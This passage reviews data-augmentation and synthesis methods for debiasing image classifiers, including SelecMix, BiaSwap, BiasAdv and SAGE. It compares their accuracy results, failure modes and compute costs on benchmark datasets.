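Nearly all random pairs in a biased dataset contain two bias-aligned images, so most blends still support the shortcut. *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) selects the pairs instead. For a red 0, it searches the same batch for either the 0 with the most different colour or the non-0 digit with the most similar colour. If 0s are usually red, the first search may find a green 0 and the second a red 4, both exceptions to the shortcut.

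The blended image takes the label of the selected image, which also contributes the larger share of the pixels. That share is drawn uniformly between 50% and 100%, so it averages 75%.

SelecMix needs to compare colours without knowing that colour is the bias attribute. It trains an auxiliary network that turns each image into a vector $z_i$ of length 1 and brings images with the same label together. For images $i$ and $k$ in a batch, let

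$$p_{i,k}=\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. If $P_i$ is the set of other images with the same label as $i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GSC}}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{k\in P_i}\hat p_{i,k}^{\,q}\,\log p_{i,k}$$

The factor $\hat p_{i,k}^{\,q}$ equals $p_{i,k}^{\,q}$, but training treats it as a constant. It gives more weight to pairs that are already similar, much as GCE gives more weight to easy examples. Red 0s are easy to group with other red 0s, so the vectors cluster largely by colour.

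The search also repeats the exceptions. A batch of 256 has about 25 images of each digit. If it contains one red 4, a same-label search will pair it with most of the other 4s, and the other search will pair it with most of the red 0s. SelecMix then blends the red 4 with about 25 different images. The rare digit's shape still dominates every blend, so this is closer to strongly augmented oversampling than feature swapping is. In a batch with no exception, SelecMix can only blend bias-aligned images.

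| Share of exceptions | Ordinary training | Random mixup | Feature swapping | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35.71 | 36.90 | 67.37 | 70.47 |
| 1% | 50.51 | 46.19 | 80.20 | 83.55 |
| 2% | 65.40 | 59.44 | 85.61 | 87.03 |
| 5% | 82.12 | 76.28 | 89.86 | 91.56 |

*Unbiased accuracy (%) on Colored MNIST, from Hwang and colleagues.*

Random mixup reduced accuracy at three of the four shares, so the gain comes from the choice of pairs and labels. At the 1% share, JTT, which only repeats images, scored 62.35%. On bias-conflicting faces, SelecMix scored 71.60%, feature swapping 61.60% and ordinary training 56.20%. These scores are somewhat optimistic because Hwang and colleagues report the best accuracy reached during training instead of using separate data to choose when to stop.

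LISA, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, pairs images by the same two rules as SelecMix but requires labels for the bias attribute. Unlike SelecMix, it also blends the class labels and doesn't favour the selected image. Hwang and colleagues compared the two methods on Colored MNIST, giving both the true bias labels. When exceptions made up 0.5% of the training images, LISA scored 60.85% and SelecMix 70.57%. At 5%, LISA scored 88.73% and SelecMix 90.23%. Keeping the blend close to the exception seems to matter most when exceptions are scarce.

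*Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (Arora and Mazumder, 2024) applies a similar idea to small training sets. The method ranks the images in each batch by the relative-difficulty weight and treats the top 5% or 10% as exceptions. It blends each exception with a bias-aligned image of the same class, so the blend's label is unambiguous. On the digits, 90% of each blend comes from the exception.

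With 3,000 coloured digits, 5% of them exceptions, these hybrids gave 74.61% accuracy, compared with 67.42% for feature swapping and 58.74% for ordinary training. Replacing them with random mixup gave 53.38%, and replacing them with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, gave 58.88%. With only 1% exceptions, or about 30 images, the hybrids gave 48.92%, so blending did not make up for having so few. Arora and Mazumder also report gains on photographs, but there they first trained their network to recognise how far an image had been rotated. They don't say whether the competing methods also had this training.

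### Changing the cue in an existing image

Instead of blending two whole images, a method can try to alter only the bias attribute. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, do this by image translation, which redraws one image in the style of another. They first train a biased classifier with GCE and give each training image the score

$$s(x)=\big|\mathbb 1[\text{correct}]-p_{\max}(x)\big|$$

where $\mathbb 1[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\max}$ is the classifier's confidence. A confident correct prediction scores near 0 and a confident mistake near 1. BiaSwap treats images that score above the average as exceptions.

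A translation network then separates each image into content and style, and generates a new image from the content of a bias-aligned image and the style of an exception. During training, a second network compares small patches of the new image with patches of the exception. BiaSwap takes most of these patches from the regions that the biased classifier relied on, so that the transferred style includes the bias attribute. In one example, a photograph of a young woman becomes one of a young man with the same smile and sunglasses. The translation must preserve apparent age because age is the label.

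BiaSwap raised accuracy from 32.67% to 85.76% on Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions. The gains on photographs were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 23.12% to 29.11% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, also with 0.5% exceptions, and from 51.03% to 58.87% on bias-conflicting faces, with 1% exceptions in training. Accuracy on bias-aligned faces stayed at 99.13%, while Nam and colleagues' reweighting method reduced it to 59.85%. This supports the idea that translated images add variety without making the model neglect common images.

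Lim, Kim and colleagues, in *BiasAdv* (2023), change the image with an adversarial attack, a small alteration calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. They train a biased model with parameters $\phi$ alongside the final model with parameters $\theta$, and look for the altered image

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\tilde x=x+\epsilon}\big[\ell(\tilde x,y;\phi)-\lambda\,\ell(\tilde x,y;\theta)\big]$$

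The first term rewards changes that make the biased model wrong. The second penalises changes that would also make the final model wrong, and is meant to protect the core feature. The attack takes three to seven small steps, each along the gradient of this objective. The final model then trains on the original and altered images together.

In one example, the attack changed the biased model's answer from 99% "old" to 99% "young", while the final model still answered 97% "old". The original and altered photographs look almost identical to a person, and both show a man, so the altered one is bias-conflicting only in its effect on the networks. Lim and colleagues support the claim that this is enough with a two-dimensional plot of the final model's features, in which altered faces lie among real exceptions.

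Their ablation on the faces is stronger evidence, because it also tests other kinds of noise.

| Added images | With ordinary training | With the method of Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 62.97 |
| Random noise | 55.00 | 64.27 |
| Attack on the final model | 50.68 | 60.80 |
| Attack on the biased model only | 56.16 | 66.13 |
| Full BiasAdv | 57.73 | 72.40 |

*Accuracy (%) on bias-conflicting faces, from Lim and colleagues.*

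Random noise accounted for about 1 point of the gain in each column. BiasAdv beat noise by 2.7 points with ordinary training and by 8.1 points with reweighting. The choice of target network matters, since attacking the final model gave worse results than adding nothing.

### Generating photographs of rare types

A generative model can produce an entirely new photograph. When the bias attribute is unlabelled, the main difficulty is deciding what the model should generate. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) derives the model's instructions from clusters in the training data.

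They first pass every image through CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, and cluster the resulting vectors within each class. They assign each cluster an invented word, then fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with prompts that combine "a photo of", the class name and the invented word. Fine-tuning adjusts only the vectors for the invented words and a small set of added weights. An invented word can then come to represent whatever the images in its cluster share, such as a forest background.

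Clustering sometimes splits one common type into many small clusters, which would then look rare. SAGE therefore merges words with similar vectors before it decides what to generate. If a merged group $G$ contains $N(G)$ training images, SAGE draws it with probability

$$P(G)=\frac{N(G)^{-1}}{\sum_{G'}N(G')^{-1}}$$

and generates as many new images as the training set contains. With two groups of 25 and 1,000 images, it would on average generate 1,000 of the rare type and 25 of the common type, which gives 1,025 of each. With more than two groups, the result usually isn't exactly balanced.

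SAGE first trains a classifier normally on the real and generated images. It then generates a second, much smaller set with the same number of images for each group, and retrains only the classifier's last layer on this set. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) also retrains only the last layer, but uses real images balanced by group labels.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
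|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| DISC | none | 88.7 | – | 73.5 |
| SAGE | none | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| JTT | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 64.6 |
| CNC | validation | 88.5 | 88.8 | – |
| DaC | validation | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| DFR | validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 89.9 | 88.9 | – |

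*Worst-group accuracy (%), from Luo and colleagues, who took most of the baseline scores from earlier papers. MaskTune hides the regions a first model relied on, DISC looks for concepts whose effect is unstable, and DaC separates images into parts and recombines them.*

SAGE scored best among methods without group labels, by 7.7 points on CelebA but only 0.8 on Waterbirds. Its ablations show that most of the gain on those two datasets did not come from training on new photographs.

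| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| With generic generated images | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| With SAGE's generated images | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Real images, then last layer retrained on generated ones | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Full SAGE | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

*Worst-group accuracy (%), from Luo and colleagues. The fourth row shows the best of three sizes of generated set.*

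In single runs, adding generated photographs to the training set improved worst-group accuracy by 4 to 6 points. Retraining the last layer on a few hundred generated images improved it by 15 points on Waterbirds and 38 on CelebA. This agrees with Hill and colleagues' results on last-layer retraining.

The size of the small set also matters. On MetaShift, the three sizes gave 62.6%, 68.5% and 73.4%, and the first is lower than the result of ordinary training. Choosing the size well seems to require the group labels that SAGE is meant to do without.

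Luo and colleagues also compare SAGE with other methods based on diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB), from Parast and colleagues in 2025, locates objects with a segmentation model and discards unsuitable images with a classifier. It scored 93.0% on Waterbirds and 85.8% on CelebA. Clustered DreamBooth, from Basu and colleagues in 2026, fine-tunes a generator for each cluster within known groups, and scored 88.1% and 84.1% on the same datasets, in that order. Both methods use group labels, either to guide generation or to choose among models. ASPIRE, a 2024 method that uses a language model to find possible shortcuts in captions, scored 78.7% and 50.5% without such labels.

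### Can the bias attribute be separated from the core feature?

All these methods depend on changing the cue without changing the class. Lee and colleagues tested whether this was possible by replacing each test image's bias vector with another image's. On Colored MNIST, the two halves had mostly separated, since $C_i$'s accuracy at recognising digits fell only from 76.08% to 71.40%, and $C_b$ still identified the colour of the image that supplied the new bias vector 94.29% of the time.

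The same test was much less successful on faces. Before the swap, $C_b$ matched the person's gender only 49.00% of the time, no better than chance. The accuracy of $C_i$ in recognising age barely changed after the swap, from 57.40% to 58.40%, but this is weak evidence of separation. Swapping a vector that contains little information about gender would leave the age prediction unchanged even if the core vector still contained the gender. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult, especially for attributes as complex as age and gender.

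If gender remains in the core vector, swapping can't create an effective counterexample. A young woman's core vector still encodes "woman" and is paired with the label "young", whatever bias vector it receives, so $C_i$ can keep using the shortcut.

Hwang and colleagues found the same weakness in their own comparison. On the faces, the biased part of the feature-swapping network predicted gender with 46.20% accuracy, and SelecMix's auxiliary network did so with 59.13%. SelecMix still scored 71.60% on bias-conflicting faces, compared with 75.00% when it used the true gender labels. Some of its benefit may therefore come from blending and repeating difficult images, whether or not they contradict the shortcut.

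On UTKFace, another face dataset, Hwang and colleagues tested four combinations of class and bias attribute. Feature swapping scored 4 to 8 points lower than ordinary training on all four. SelecMix scored higher than ordinary training on all four, but by less than 1 point on three. Hwang and colleagues also warn that SelecMix could increase reliance on the bias if a network learned the core feature first, because the auxiliary network would then group images by that feature instead of the bias.

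Luo and colleagues check whether SAGE's clusters follow the bias attribute by measuring purity, the share of images whose background or gender is the most common one in their cluster. Purity was 93.66% on Waterbirds, 98.17% on CelebA and 72.49% on MetaShift.

Even with a purity of 98.17% on CelebA, every blond man could be in a cluster dominated by women. That purity leaves about 3,340 of the 182,637 images in clusters dominated by the other gender, and only 1,569 of the images show blond men. On Waterbirds, the same calculation shows that at least 55% of the exceptions were in clusters whose most common background matched their own, although this count includes a validation set with many more exceptions than usual.

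### When a new example repeats the bias or loses its label

A generator trained on biased images can reproduce the bias. In an ablation of BiaSwap, Kim and colleagues stopped sorting images into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting ones before pairing them. Accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 86.03% to 43.04%, below the 48.76% of ordinary training. On bias-conflicting faces it fell from 58.87% to 45.0%. They explain that most pairs then consisted of two bias-aligned images, and that translating one into the style of the other produced another bias-aligned image. This would be true if both images showed the same digit, such as two red 0s, but giving a 0 the colour of a 1 would still produce a bias-conflicting image.

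The generic images in SAGE's ablation may have the same problem. When the prompt is only for a photo of a waterbird, Stable Diffusion presumably generates a water background most of the time. Adding such images lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 70.5%, but this result comes from a single run, so the drop could be due to chance.

The opposite failure is to change the class along with the cue. Kim and colleagues tested a style-transfer method that repaints images with the textures of paintings. In one case, it turned an 8 pink but destroyed its shape, so the image was still labelled 8 but no longer looked like one. Accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 48.76% to 40.79%. On faces, the method damaged the image by changing the skin's texture but left the shortcut, gender, unchanged.

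SelecMix has a milder version of this risk. If it blends 51% of a red 4 with 49% of a red 0, it labels the ambiguous shape simply as 4, whereas LISA would label it as roughly half of each. DDB filters its output, but SAGE has no step for discarding a generated landbird labelled "waterbird". A rare cluster may also reflect an unusual pose or lighting, in which case SAGE generates more variety unrelated to the shortcut.

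### Cost and comparison with simple augmentation

Colour jitter takes a few arithmetic operations per pixel and needs no additional network. Random mixup takes about as little computation, but SelecMix also trains an auxiliary network, which roughly doubles the computation when the two networks are of similar size.

BiasAdv needs more compute because each step of its attack runs through both the biased and the final model. Three to seven steps add 6 to 14 forward and backward passes for every training image, before the final model trains on the result. BiaSwap must train a translation network before it can produce any new examples.

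SAGE probably takes the most computation. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 100 epochs on two graphics cards, with four images per card at each step, which is about two million updates for the 162,770 training images of CelebA. SAGE then generates another 162,770 photographs, each of which takes many passes through the generator. This only has to be done once for each dataset, because later classifiers can reuse the images.

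None of the six papers reports whether colour jitter or rotation would have worked as well as the constructed examples under equal conditions. The closest comparisons are with random mixup and random noise, and the constructed examples did better than both. Lee and colleagues also used random crops and flips on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and the face images, so feature swapping apparently improved results beyond what those achieved.

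Results from other papers are less favourable. Ahn and colleagues gave every method the same augmentation on Multi-bias MNIST, and feature swapping did far worse than their resampling method. On bias-conflicting faces, Han and colleagues' augmented resampling scored about 5 points higher than SelecMix and 4 points higher than BiasAdv. But Han and colleagues started from a pretrained network, while Lim and colleagues trained their BiasAdv network from scratch, and this difference could easily account for the lead over BiasAdv.
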